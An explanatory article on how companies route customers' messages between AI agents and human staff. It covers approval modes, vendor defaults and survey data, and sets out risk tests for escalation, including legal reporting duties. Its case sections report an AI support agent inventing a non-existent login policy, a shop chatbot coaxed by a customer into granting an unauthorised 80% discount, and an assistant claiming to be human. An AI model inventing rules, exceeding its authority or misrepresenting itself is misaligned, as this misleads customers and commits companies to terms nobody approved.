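# When an AI agent that answers customers for a brand should hand the case to a person

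## What can an AI agent do with a customer's message?

Companies answer customers through website chat, email, phone, direct messages on WhatsApp or Instagram, and public replies to posts and reviews. More and more of them leave part of this work to AI agents, which are language-model systems that read a customer's message, look things up, and can reply or act, for example by issuing a refund. Because the agent's messages go out in the company's name, the company has to decide which messages the agent may answer alone, which replies staff should see first, and which cases staff should handle themselves.

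Estimates of how common such agents are vary by survey. Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, surveyed 3,075 service professionals in March and April 2026 and reported that 66% of service organisations used AI agents, up from 39% in 2025. That figure includes agents used for internal work, such as routing cases to the right employee, as well as those that reply to customers. Sinch, which sells messaging services, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers for *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) and found that 62% of organisations had agents live in customer communications, on 3.3 channels on average. Chat and email were the most common channels. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* puts each of them at over six in ten of the organisations in Sinch's survey, and social media, texting and WhatsApp-type messaging at about half.

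Official statistics give a much smaller number. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2% of businesses use AI to produce goods or deliver services, and 28.2% of those use virtual agents or chatbots. That is about 5% of all businesses, and the same calculation gives about 14% for firms with 100 or more employees. The Canadian survey covers farms, builders and tiny firms, while the vendors surveyed large enterprises and service departments, so the figures can all be right. Adoption by companies also doesn't show how many customers use the tools. According to IT-Online's *Customers prefer third-party GenAI that chatbots* (2026), the research firm Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers early in 2026 and found no statistically significant change since 2022 in how many use company chatbots.

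### From intake to log

Suppose a customer orders boots from an online shop and they do not arrive. She comments under the shop's latest Instagram photo, "Ordered two weeks ago, still nothing. Does anyone work here?"

In the first step, intake, software collects new messages from every channel the shop has connected, and it may already drop some. HeyCMO is a small vendor whose agent handles comments, mentions and direct messages. Its documentation, *Engagement Response*, describes a run that takes up to 50 unread brand mentions from X, ignores any more than 24 hours old so that nobody gets an automatic answer days late, and strips control characters from the text before the model reads it.

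Next, HeyCMO's agent sorts each message into one of five classes, which determines how the message is handled: lead (a possible sale), question, complaint, positive or spam. The boots comment is a complaint phrased as a question, so a classifier could plausibly label it a question. In a shop that had switched on automatic replies to questions and kept complaints for its staff, the complaint would then get an automatic reply instead of going to a person.

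Then the agent looks up what it needs, usually the company's policy (how long delivery takes, when a refund is due) and the facts of the order. Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets* lists written procedures, public help articles and similar solved tickets among the sources its assistant uses to suggest replies to support staff. The order is easy to find when the customer has logged in to the website. When the customer comments on an Instagram photo, the agent may have only a username, and without an order number it can look up only the policy.

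The model drafts a reply from this material, and then software or a person checks it and decides what happens to it. Some products run part of the check before any drafting. According to *How to configure escalation rules* by Klaviyo, a marketing-software company, its rules run before the agent generates a response, so a message that matches a rule goes straight to a person. Each rule has a trigger, which is a condition that causes escalation, such as a request for a person. Other checks need the draft, because they compare the agent's confidence in it with a threshold that the company has set.

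Whatever the outcome, the last step is to record what happened. In Zendesk's product, a reply that a staff member approves goes out under that person's name, while the ticket attributes automatic actions to the assistant. HeyCMO archives rejected drafts with the reason for the rejection. Such records become useful later. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for recording work that people and agents share, and gives the invented example of a founder who approves an agent's drafts to customers. Six weeks in, a customer disputes a charge, citing a refund policy that the agent got wrong. The founder still has the customer's email and the final reply, but the supplier keeps the agent's draft in its logs for only thirty days, and nobody wrote down why the founder accepted it. Any business that saves only the messages it sends could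 easily have the same gap in its records.

### The choices at the check

The software can do seven things with the boots comment. It can stay silent, post a fixed acknowledgement, send the agent's reply, submit that reply for approval, reply and flag the comment to a person, flag it without replying, or hand the case over.

Not replying is appropriate for spam, and HeyCMO's agent doesn't reply to messages classified as spam. When a real complaint gets no reply, an earlier step has usually gone wrong. For instance, the classifier may have mistaken an angry comment containing a link for spam.

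A fixed acknowledgement is a text that staff wrote in advance, such as "Sorry about this. Please send us your order number in a direct message and we will look into it." Because it is the same for every late parcel, it cannot contain an invented delivery date. It also moves the matter out of public view, which Salesforce's *Why Your Business Needs Social Media Customer Service* recommends for complicated problems and those involving personal information. But it does not find the parcel, and if nobody reads the direct messages, the customer will have complained twice without getting help.

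With an autonomous reply, the agent sends its own text before any person sees it. Under the photo, it might apologise and explain that orders currently take up to fifteen working days. If it has found the order, it could add the tracking status, but a careful set-up would keep that for a private message because everyone else reading the comments would see it. A wrong date would stay up under the shop's name until somebody noticed.

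In draft approval, the agent writes the same reply, but a member of staff must approve, edit or reject it before the customer sees anything. Drafts can therefore pile up overnight, and products differ in how they handle this. According to Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, a company that has Fin, Intercom's AI agent, ask staff for input can also set a time limit. If nobody answers in time, Fin keeps waiting, hands the case to a person or a team, or sends its latest draft, depending on the setting. With the last setting, the draft becomes an autonomous reply whenever staff miss the limit. Customers can see when a person has approved a reply in Intercom's web chat, because it carries a "Reviewed by" line with that person's first name.

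The agent can flag a message, which means bringing it to a person's attention, with or without answering it. If the boots comment is the third that day about the same courier, the shop may want the agent to answer the customer and also flag the comment so that someone in the warehouse hears about the courier. If the agent flags a message without replying, staff decide what to say, and the customer hears nothing until one of them acts.

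Handover goes further than flagging by moving the conversation, with its history, to a person who must deal with it, and the agent stops answering. By default, Fin first posts a short message such as "Let me connect you with a teammate". This works in a chat window, but there is no chat window to pass on under a photo, so the employee either answers in the comments or opens a private conversation.

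Real products mix these choices. HeyCMO's agent always escalates a complaint to a person, who must deal with it but can use or ignore the draft the agent attaches. A reply and an action on the same message can also be handled differently. Zendesk's customers can let the assistant check an order's shipping status without asking, but a refund in most cases still needs a person's approval. Perrott's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* describes a similar split at Intercom, where Fin works through a task, pauses at a sensitive step until a member of staff decides, then continues.

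Shahid and colleagues follow one refund through several of these stages. The agent retrieves the order history, drafts a response and proposes a credit. The credit is above a policy limit, so the agent asks for review. The reviewer rewrites the wording, changes the amount and records the reason as goodwill. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer has to approve it before a different agent issues the credit. Because one refund can take this much review, companies do not send every message down the same path.

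### Where the person stands

A person can take part before a reply goes out, while the conversation is running, or after it has ended.

A person who reviews each reply before it goes out can stop a mistake from reaching the customer, if they notice it. But someone must then read every reply, including repeated answers about opening hours.

Watching live means the agent answers on its own and a person can take over at any moment. Small businesses often work this way on WhatsApp. Meta (2026) announced in June that more than a million businesses were using its Business Agent on WhatsApp and Messenger, and it tells owners they can step in whenever they like, for example to close a sale or when a conversation gets too complex. CX Today's *Meta Brings AI Business Agent to WhatsApp to Power 24/7 Customer Service* reports more than 10 million conversations a week, a figure from Meta's first-quarter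 earnings call. The two figures have different dates, but together they suggest something like ten conversations a week for the average business, few enough for an owner to follow. But Meta also sells the agent as a way to answer customers while the owner sleeps. Nobody is watching then, and the owner learns what happened from the chat history, or from the morning briefing on overnight chats that Meta has begun to offer to some businesses.

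A person who reviews afterwards reads replies that customers already have, and can correct one, apologise for it, or change the agent's instructions so that the mistake does not recur. HeyCMO's agent produces a summary for this review after each run. The example in the documentation lists 28 drafted replies, four of them already sent automatically on LinkedIn, and two escalated complaints. Some companies will read everything at first and a sample later. Shahid and colleagues' protocol includes this change, moving from a trial mode in which an editor has to approve each piece of work to a production mode in which the editor only spot-checks.

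One company can use all three arrangements at once. The boots shop might require approval for anything it posts in public, let the agent chat on WhatsApp during opening hours while an employee watches, and leave delivery questions on its website to the agent, with someone reading a sample of the answers every Friday. HeyCMO's customers switch on automatic replies separately for each channel and class of message, so a company can thank people automatically on LinkedIn and still approve every word on X. WABetaInfo reports that owners using the WhatsApp Business app can switch between writing every reply themselves, choosing from the agent's suggestions and letting the agent take part, using the bar at the bottom of the chat.

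The arrangement can also change as staff come to trust the agent. HeyCMO expects its customers to review roughly the first 50 drafts, and its dashboard suggests turning on automatic replies for a channel after a run of drafts there is approved without edits. Fifty drafts is a small test, since an agent that gets one reply in fifty wrong still has a better than one-in-three chance of getting fifty in a row right.

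### What products do by default

Companies can choose many of these settings, but the defaults differ considerably between products. HeyCMO holds every drafted reply in an approval inbox until the company using it decides otherwise. The vendor's reason is that a company cannot undo a bad automatic reply on a public timeline.

Fin answers by itself and brings in a person when the customer clearly asks for one, when it detects strong frustration or anger, or when the conversation goes round in circles. Only a clear request leads to an immediate transfer. Fin may first try again to solve an angry customer's problem, and it offers a person to a customer who repeats the same thing over three turns. If it has reason to make that offer again straight away, it escalates instead.

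Companies can add rules and written guidance on top. Intercom advises them to keep the guidance narrow, saying that most customers accept an offer of a person even when Fin could have solved the problem. That may be right, but Intercom also has a financial interest, since it bills for conversations that Fin resolves and does not count those that staff take over. Intercom acknowledges that if a company tells Fin in its written guidance not to escalate and a customer plainly asks for a person, Fin may escalate anyway.

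By default, Salesforce's voice agent transfers callers as soon as they ask for a person. Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff* presents this as a limitation, because the agent cannot collect any details first, and shows companies how to change it. After the change, callers may have to give an email address before the agent transfers them.

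## Why keep a person involved in replies made in a company's name?

Putting a person between the agent and the customer costs the company wages and usually makes the customer wait longer. Companies that do it anyway worry about four kinds of mistake: a wrong answer they have to honour, an invented rule that spreads, a promise the agent had no authority to make, and a tone that offends. Each has happened in a well-known case, though it is clearer in some cases than in others that a person would have prevented the damage.

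### Wrong answers the company has to honour

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and the same day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight there from Vancouver. The airline has reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the immediate family, and Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about them. According to its answer, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. The answer linked to an Air Canada page with the opposite rule, that customers could not claim the fare after travelling.

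Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction a few days later. In February 2023, after weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. The employee also said Air Canada had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still got no refund and went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

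In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading and made negligently, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because in effect it made the chatbot a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

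Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another and should not have to check one against the other. The airline also relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy. Rivers ordered it to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

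The sum is small, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. The case is also weaker evidence about AI than people often assume, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the chatbot's error as an AI hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact, but an employee may have written the wrong rule into a script.

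A reviewer who knew the fare rules would have caught the mistake before Moffatt saw it. A person did get involved later, a year before the decision, and had both the screenshot and the correct rule, but the case still went to the tribunal. Bringing in a person helps the customer only if that person has the authority to correct the mistake.

### Invented rules and unauthorised promises

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the startup Anysphere, were logged out when they switched between devices. Those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam", who said the logouts were expected under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was an AI agent and the policy did not exist. The story spread on Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell,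 one of Cursor's founders, then apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out.

Goldman gives no count of cancellations, and *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of such cases, describes them only as reported, so the cost to Cursor is unknown. More important, customers were reporting a fault, and the agent told them it was a deliberate rule, which gave them no reason to keep reporting it. A new employee might also have guessed wrongly, but one who got several such emails in a day would probably have asked an engineer.

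Cursor could have prevented this without having a person read every email, by requiring the agent to find a written policy before citing one and to escalate when it found none. The company has kept using AI for support, at least internally, where a wrong answer misleads a colleague rather than a paying customer. According to *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025), an AI help desk handled 80% of its employees' support tickets by that December.

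An agent can also offer something the company never meant to give. In February 2026 the owner of a small British business asked for legal advice on Reddit. By his own unverified account, a customer persuaded his website's chatbot to grant a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80%, and placed an order for more than £8,000. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reports that the owner wrote to cancel the order, and the customer gave him three days to honour it or face the small claims court. If £8,000 was the full price, the customer would have paid about £1,600. The owner said he would lose thousands on materials alone.

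The owner added that he used the chatbot to answer questions between 6pm and 9am, when he was not around, and that it had worked well for more than six months. He wrote that the customer had spent an hour with it and had started by asking it to work out percentages on an imaginary order. Readers disagreed about whether he had to honour the discount. That may depend partly on what he had set the chatbot up to do, and dev.ua quotes him as saying customers could use it to register orders.

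Anyone watching that chat would have ended it early, but the owner used a chatbot because nobody was there to watch. For a business like his, limiting what the agent can give away would be cheaper than paying someone to watch. If the online checkout accepts only the discount codes he has created, a code the model makes up won't work. The customer could still argue that the shop had made a promise, so the agent would also need a rule to leave any request for a special price until the morning.

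### Offence without a factual error

Woolworths, an Australian supermarket chain, has had a digital assistant called Olive since 2018. RNZ's *Australian supermarket giant reins in AI assistant claiming to be human* (2026) reports complaints that customers posted online early in 2026 about phone calls with it. After one customer gave a date of birth, Olive said its mother was born in the same year. Another disliked the "fake banter" and the typing sounds, and a third wrote that Olive had kept claiming to be a real person. None of these three complaints was about a wrong price or a missing order.

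Many readers thought this was a language model out of control. Woolworths said an employee had written the birthday lines several years earlier to make Olive more personal, and that the company had removed them because of customer feedback. Mediaweek's *Woolworths reins in AI helper 'Olive' after unhinged 'mother' chats* also quotes a spokesperson who said that feedback on Olive had been very positive and that many customers had noted its personality.

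The University of Sydney's *Woolworths' AI agent rambled about its 'mother'* (2026) presents the episode as a reminder that companies cannot outsource accountability to an algorithm. That is true, but the agent, Olive, was repeating lines that an employee had written and that had stayed in use for years. The case is therefore a poor argument for having a person approve each reply in advance. The lines probably sounded different once callers were used to AI that converses fluently, and Woolworths had announced a more capable Olive, built with Google, only that January. It would have helped if someone had re-read old scripts and listened to a sample of calls. Instead, customers noticed the problem, and the company acted on their complaints.

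### Private and public replies

All four cases began in private website chats, emails and phone calls. Air Canada's became public through the tribunal's published decision, and the other three when customers or the business owner described them online. So a private channel gives a company only limited protection. Moffatt's screenshot became evidence, and eWeek could still quote Sam's email limiting each subscription to one device after the Reddit post containing it was gone.

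Anyone can read a public reply as soon as the agent posts it. If the agent wrongly says in an email that refunds take thirty days instead of ten, it misleads one customer, but if it posts the same sentence under an Instagram photo, everyone who reads the comments may take it as the shop's policy. Those readers also can't see the order history, so a reply that makes sense to the customer can look evasive to them. The company can delete the comment, but someone may already have copied it.

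Apologies are also a risk, because customers may read them as admissions. An agent that writes "we are sorry we lost your parcel" admits something nobody has checked, whereas "we are sorry your parcel has not arrived" only expresses sympathy. The legal effect varies by place. In British Columbia, a law has kept apologies from counting as admissions of liability since 2006. None of the four cases was decided on the basis of an apology. Rivers recorded the Air Canada employee's phrase "misleading words" among the facts, but he based his reasoning on the chatbot's answer and the contradictory page. A company can deal with much of this risk by setting the wording of apologies in advance. Staff can then judge the cases where the company has to say who was at fault.

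Slow public replies are also risky, because an impostor may answer first. AARP, an American organisation for older people, warns of scammers who watch for complaints on social media and reply with fake information. It cites a 33% increase in customer-service impersonation on social media that Amazon reported over about two months. This is a reason to let the agent post something quickly when a complaint would otherwise wait overnight for a member of staff. But the usual safe acknowledgement, which asks the customer to send the order number in a private message, is also what an impostor would write.

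Research on hotels suggests that replying to public reviews is worth some effort. In *Online Reputation Management* (2017), Proserpio and Zervas compared hotels' ratings on Tripadvisor, where managers often reply to reviews, with their ratings on sites where managers seldom do. Hotels that began replying gained 0.12 stars on average and received 12% more reviews, with fewer but longer negative ones. In *Channels of Impact* (2018), Chevalier, Dover and Mayzlin used a similar comparison and found that replies encouraged people to write more reviews, especially negative ones. Both studies cover a time when managers or their staff wrote the replies, so it is uncertain whether replies from an AI agent would have the same effects. If reviewers respond because they sense that a manager has read their complaint, as both papers suggest, they may react less to replies they recognise as automatic.

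### What customers say

The Better Business Bureau (BBB), a North American non-profit that collects complaints about companies, published a study of AI in customer service in June 2026. The BBB had received more than 100,000 complaints, reviews and scam reports mentioning AI or automation in three years (Brown, 2026, *90% of BBB customer reviews that mention AI services express negative experience*). According to KRCU's *Consumer Handbook*, complaints rose from 22,351 in 2023 to 25,372 in 2024 and 33,809 in 2025, and reviews rose from 3,840 to 6,061 and then 6,631. More than 90% of the nearly 20,000 reviews since 2023 were negative, and many reviewers had been unable to reach a person.

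These numbers are weak evidence of how often AI agents fail. People go to the BBB when something has gone wrong, so the numbers leave out the customers an agent helped. Many more companies used AI agents in 2025 than in 2023, so complaints could rise even if the agents improved. The count also includes complaints about automation in general, and many of the complaints concern online retailers and technology companies, so some may not be about an agent's replies.

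Surveys of general consumers give a more mixed picture. In Gartner's customer survey from early 2026, 50% said generative AI made their dealings with companies easier, and 87% said companies using it must offer a way to reach a person (Gartner, 2026). Asked what might change their minds, those unwilling to use AI most often chose the option of switching to a person. Only 27% would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, according to a later release from the same survey (Gartner, 2026). The research firm Metrigy found that 61.7% of consumers considered AI's effect on customer service positive, apparently counting only those who had noticed an effect.

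Companies with a commercial interest in the results ran or commissioned several of the other surveys. AnswerConnect (2026), which sells call answering by people, surveyed 6,000 consumers in the US, the UK and Canada and reported that 85% would rather speak to a real person. Tangermann's *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (2026) describes a poll of 1,001 American adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI agents. Only 13.6% trusted AI with a complex request today, but about 85% said they would probably accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Both results favor the companies behind them. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* draws on a larger study of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries, but Qualtrics also sells customer-experience software. Its comparison with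 other tasks also puts customer service at a disadvantage, because a customer who wants a refund is harder to satisfy than someone who wants a recipe.

Asking whether customers prefer a person to AI also leaves out how long they would have to wait for the person. In Parloa's poll, 25.9% named a bot that does not understand them as their greatest annoyance, but 22.8% named long hold times. Customers don't avoid AI in general, either. Gartner found that, for their latest service problem, they were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT as the company's own chatbot. The surveys are therefore good evidence that customers want a way out of the automated conversation, but much weaker evidence that they want an employee to read each reply before it goes out.

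Some companies now advertise their human customer-service staff. Modern Retail's *Customer-service phone lines are getting a second look thanks to AI fatigue* describes Sproos, a showerhead brand that opened a staffed phone line in the summer of 2026. It gets about 30 calls a day, and one of the founders answers many of them himself. Trade Coffee, which sells coffee subscriptions, has about six people on the phones and hires only former baristas, whose calls can last half an hour. At that volume, a company can make conversation part of the product.

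### The case for letting the agent answer

Larger companies cannot answer every message that way. According to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's customer-service system handles more than two million conversations a month. If an employee spent one minute checking each of them, this would take about 33,000 hours a month, which is full-time work for roughly 200 people. Customers on a live chat or phone call would also have to wait for each check.

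Most of that effort would go into messages that carry little risk. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, found that customers often got in touch just to ask whether they had paid. An agent that can look up the account can answer in seconds, at any hour, and having a person read the answer first adds almost nothing. In an older report, the CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, similarly found banks' chatbots useful for basic inquiries but less effective as problems became more complex.

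People make mistakes too: an employee wrote Olive's birthday lines, and Air Canada's staff let a claim worth a few hundred dollars turn into a tribunal case. Employees also get tired, forget policy changes and paste the wrong template into replies. The fair comparison is therefore between the agent's error rate and that of the staff who would otherwise reply. Fox News advises companies to ask chatbot vendors for real-world data on how their bots compare with human agents in efficiency, accuracy and customer satisfaction. An agent is also easier to correct than a department. Once Air Canada had updated its chatbot, every later customer would get the right rule, whereas a hundred employees would each have to learn it.

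Companies can also insure part of the remaining risk. PYMNTS reports that since May 2025 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has offered cover, through a startup called Armilla, for businesses that face claims over a faulty AI product.

This argument seems right to me for routine questions, but an average error rate doesn't show how errors cluster. A tired employee may give one customer the wrong refund date, while an agent with the wrong policy, or none, can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks until somebody notices. The messages where a mistake matters most are also rare, so an agent can be more accurate than the staff overall and still do worse on those. A company can therefore accept the case for autonomous replies to most messages and still want a person to handle some.

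### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

Neither Klarna nor the Commonwealth Bank went back to having people write or check every reply, though critics of automation often cite them as companies that tried it and turned back. In both cases, the change concerned how many staff the company needed and how customers could reach them.

Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company was testing a scheme in which people log in, as Uber drivers do, and work remotely. Klarna hoped these workers would eventually replace the few thousand agents it employed through contractors. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*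 carries Siemiatkowski's reply to the many headlines that treated this as the end of the AI experiment, in which he said Klarna was giving AI more customer-service work, not less.

Later figures support Siemiatkowski. In November 2025, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025), he said that the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time employees and had saved $60 million. CX Dive reports that by 2026 the assistant answered the easy questions and Klarna was recruiting human agents from among its customers. Siemiatkowski described human help as a "VIP experience", but also said that Klarna must offer it to everyone who wants it. Those aims could conflict if human agents become too expensive to offer to everyone. He says that customer satisfaction with the new agents is very high, but that is his own assessment.

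The Commonwealth Bank introduced an AI voice bot on its phone line in June 2025 and announced the next month that it no longer needed 45 customer-service jobs. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* explains that the bot asked callers what they wanted and passed them to the right specialist, so it mostly sorted calls. The bank claimed that the bot was reducing calls, but the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that calls were rising and that managers offered overtime and put team leaders on the phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business considerations, so it admitted to bad planning but not to bad replies from the bot.

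A year later the bank had automated much more of its chat service. Brunskill, in *CBA replaced hundreds of offshore roles with AI*, cites a Bloomberg report that hundreds of overseas workers who supported the service, many of them contractors near Johannesburg, had lost their jobs. A manager at the bank said that about 85% of customers' self-service messaging queries in May 2026 were resolved within the messaging channel. Information Age takes this to mean that the chatbot handled almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, which is a stronger claim than the manager's words support. The bank also told Bloomberg that it had added more than 140 jobs at its Australian call centres in the six months before the report.

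## Which messages should go to a person?

A message that is easy to answer can still be dangerous to get wrong, which is a problem for the many companies that leave easy messages to the agent and hard ones to staff. "Can I take two of these tablets at once?" needs a one-line answer, but the wrong one could put the customer in hospital. A question about combining three discount codes takes more working out, but a mistake costs the shop a few pounds. Companies can sort messages better by asking how bad a wrong reply would be, whether they could undo it, who would see it, whether the agent has the authority to decide, and whether the facts are clear.

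### The five tests

Severity means the worst result that could plausibly follow from a wrong reply, which is often much worse than the usual result. Most people who ask whether a gas heater can run overnight would come to no harm from a careless answer, but the company has to plan for the customer whose blocked flue could cause carbon monoxide poisoning.

Whether the company can undo a mistake depends as much on the action as on the subject of the message. If the agent freezes a customer's card in error, staff can unfreeze it in a minute, but a payment released to a fraudster may be gone for good. A bank can therefore let its agent lock accounts but leave unlocking them to staff. Timing matters too, because correcting a wrong delivery date comes too late if the customer has already taken the day off work to wait for the parcel.

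A public reply reaches more people, but a private one can also reach the wrong person. Some couples share an email address, so a message about a pregnancy-test order may reveal the order to the partner who didn't place it.

An agent may know the answer to a request without having the authority to act on it. Even if it can correctly predict nine times in ten that a manager would waive a £15 late fee, the manager still has to approve the waiver. If the company changes its policy to let the agent waive one late fee per customer per year, most of those cases no longer need a person.

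When the facts are unclear, the agent should usually ask the customer before it escalates. If the order number is missing, for example, the agent can ask for it. But some facts stay unclear even after the agent asks. If the courier's record shows a delivery and the customer says nothing came, a person has to decide whom to believe.

A severe risk is enough on its own to send a case to a person, and so is a decision the agent has no authority to make. The five test results shouldn't be added into one score, since a private channel doesn't make bad medical advice any safer. If the only concern is how many people will read the reply, draft approval is usually enough. The agent should reply on its own to a message that passes all five tests. How cautious to be with doubtful messages depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which a company has to estimate when it sets its thresholds.

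### When somebody may be in danger

When a customer reports an injury or an unsafe product, the agent should first reply with a text that staff wrote in advance. It should tell the customer to stop using the product, keep the broken parts, and get medical help if anyone is hurt. The agent should immediately send the case to whoever handles product safety, ahead of the ordinary queue. That person finds out what happened, decides whether to stop selling the product, and answers any question about fault. The agent should not offer a replacement, because it could have the same defect. Near misses should be handled the same way, since a customer who writes "the kettle handle snapped, luckily it was empty" is reporting a defect that could scald someone.

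If a customer writing to a lender about missed payments adds that there is no point in going on, the agent should stop discussing the payments, give the emergency number and a crisis line for the customer's country (988 in the United States), and alert a trained person immediately. "This checkout makes me want to die" is almost certainly a figure of speech, but the agent should still pass it on, because an employee can make sure in a minute. A company that runs its agent around the clock needs somebody on call for these messages at all hours. If nobody is on call, the agent must not suggest that a person is reading.

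When fraud is in progress, an agent can be more useful than a person in the first minute. If a customer has just read a security code to a caller, the account needs to be locked before anything else, and software can do that faster than an employee can open the chat. A person then has to trace the payments and decide about reimbursement. The agent also can't be sure who is writing, because the fraudster may be the one asking it to change the phone number on the account. So it can lock an account on little evidence, but it needs much stronger proof of identity to unlock one or change its contact details.

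Vulnerable customers are people whose circumstances make them more likely to come to harm, for example through bereavement, illness, debt or difficulty understanding what they read. An agent can easily escalate their cases too often. A blind customer who asks when the shop closes wants the closing time, and a rule that transferred everyone who mentioned a disability would make disabled customers wait longer than anyone else. Similarly, Jake Moffatt was newly bereaved and needed Air Canada's chatbot to give him the correct fare rule. The agent should answer routine questions and make simple adjustments, such as sending a bill in large print. A person should take over when the customer's circumstances affect a decision, such as whether a widow who missed three payments should pay the penalty.

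### Complaints, claims and exceptions

If a customer alleges discrimination or misconduct by an employee, the agent should acknowledge the report, ask when and where it happened if the customer hasn't said, and hand the case to someone outside the employee's team. It should not comment further on the incident, because defending the employee would prejudge the complaint, and so would saying "we are sorry our driver was racist". Software that routes complaints by location would send a complaint about a driver to the depot where the driver works, and perhaps to the driver's friend.

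Legal threats range from a figure of speech to a formal letter. If a customer whose refund went out yesterday writes "I'll see you in court", the agent can usually give the refund date and flag the message. If a message names a claim, a sum or a deadline, the agent should pass it to a person the same day and send the customer a short acknowledgement that doesn't discuss who is right. The British shop owner whose chatbot agreed to an 80% discount had three days to respond before the customer went to court, so a weekly review of flagged messages would have been too late.

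A reporter can quote any reply as the company's position. If the sender claims to work for a newspaper or a regulator, the agent should give the official contact address, alert the person responsible and answer nothing else, including questions it would answer for a customer. The agent also shouldn't trust the claim, because anyone can pose as an inspector to get somebody's order history.

With a privacy request, such as a demand to see or delete personal data, the agent can acknowledge the message, record the date and ask what the customer wants. A person should check the customer's identity and decide what to release. Sending personal data to the wrong person is almost impossible to undo, and the data may include information about someone else.

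Requests for a refund outside the company's policy should go to a person because the agent has no authority to approve them. The agent should state the rule accurately, ask for the customer's reason and pass both to someone who may grant an exception. It shouldn't hint at the outcome, since "I'm sure they'll understand" is close to a promise.

Repeated failure is hard to detect when a customer starts a new chat. Fin's three-turn rule misses a customer who gives up after two turns and tries again the next week. An agent that looks only at the current conversation will treat the fourth attempt as the first. The check should therefore count contacts about the same order across channels, and after two failed attempts one named person should be responsible for the problem until it is solved.

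The agent should transfer any customer who asks for a person, however minor the issue. Some customers distrust machines, and some places give customers a legal right to a person. The agent can ask what the issue is so that it reaches the right employee, but the transfer shouldn't depend on the answer. If nobody is on duty, the agent should tell the customer when somebody will be.

### Messages that start a legal duty

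Some messages create a legal duty for the company, and it makes little or no difference whether an employee, an AI agent or nobody reads them first.

The rules for drug makers are the most precise. Under guideline E2D(R1) from ICH, the international body that harmonises drug regulation, a side-effect report must contain at least a suspected reaction, a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. An age or a sex is enough to identify the patient. If a father comments under the company's own post, signing his name, that its allergy syrup put his eight-year-old daughter in hospital with a seizure, he has probably supplied all four. On platforms that the company runs, the reporting period starts when he posts those details. Elsewhere it generally starts when any of the company's staff or contractors has them. For a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, the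 company then has at most 15 calendar days to report to the regulator.

The European Medicines Agency's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026) put the guideline into effect in March 2026 and gave companies until 18 September to adapt. US regulations in the eCFR, the official online edition, also allow 15 calendar days from when the company first receives the information.

Under the ICH guideline, reports should keep the customer's own words and avoid inferences. An agent that condenses "her lips went blue" into "allergic reaction" has replaced the customer's words with an inference, so the handover has to include the original message as well as any summary. Companies should also record some events that did no harm, including overdoses and most exposures during pregnancy. Even if a customer calmly asks, "I took these before I knew I was pregnant, is that all right?",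 the agent must not simply answer and close the chat.

Drug makers don't have to search platforms they don't run, but if they systematically analyse what people write about their medicines on social media, they must document the purpose, sources and method, and assess any side effects they find. A drug maker using a tool like HeyCMO's, which collects brand mentions, would therefore involve its safety department as well as its marketing staff.

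Ordinary products have a shorter reporting deadline in the United States. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report certain hazards, including defects that could create a substantial risk of injury, within 24 hours of obtaining the information. A company that is truly unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The duty to report can apply even if nobody has been hurt.

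A company probably can't excuse itself by saying that only its software saw a safety complaint. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Imputed knowledge* (2013), the Commission treats a firm as knowing what reached an employee capable of understanding its significance. Although an AI agent is not an employee, the Commission also treats the firm as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking due care over complaints, and a firm that let an agent close safety complaints without a person reading them would struggle to show due care. An older edition of the regulations' *Time computations* sets five days, excluding weekends and holidays, as the longest reasonable time for such information to reach senior management. A flag left in a shared inbox for two weeks would exceed that limit even if the agent had recognised the danger at once.

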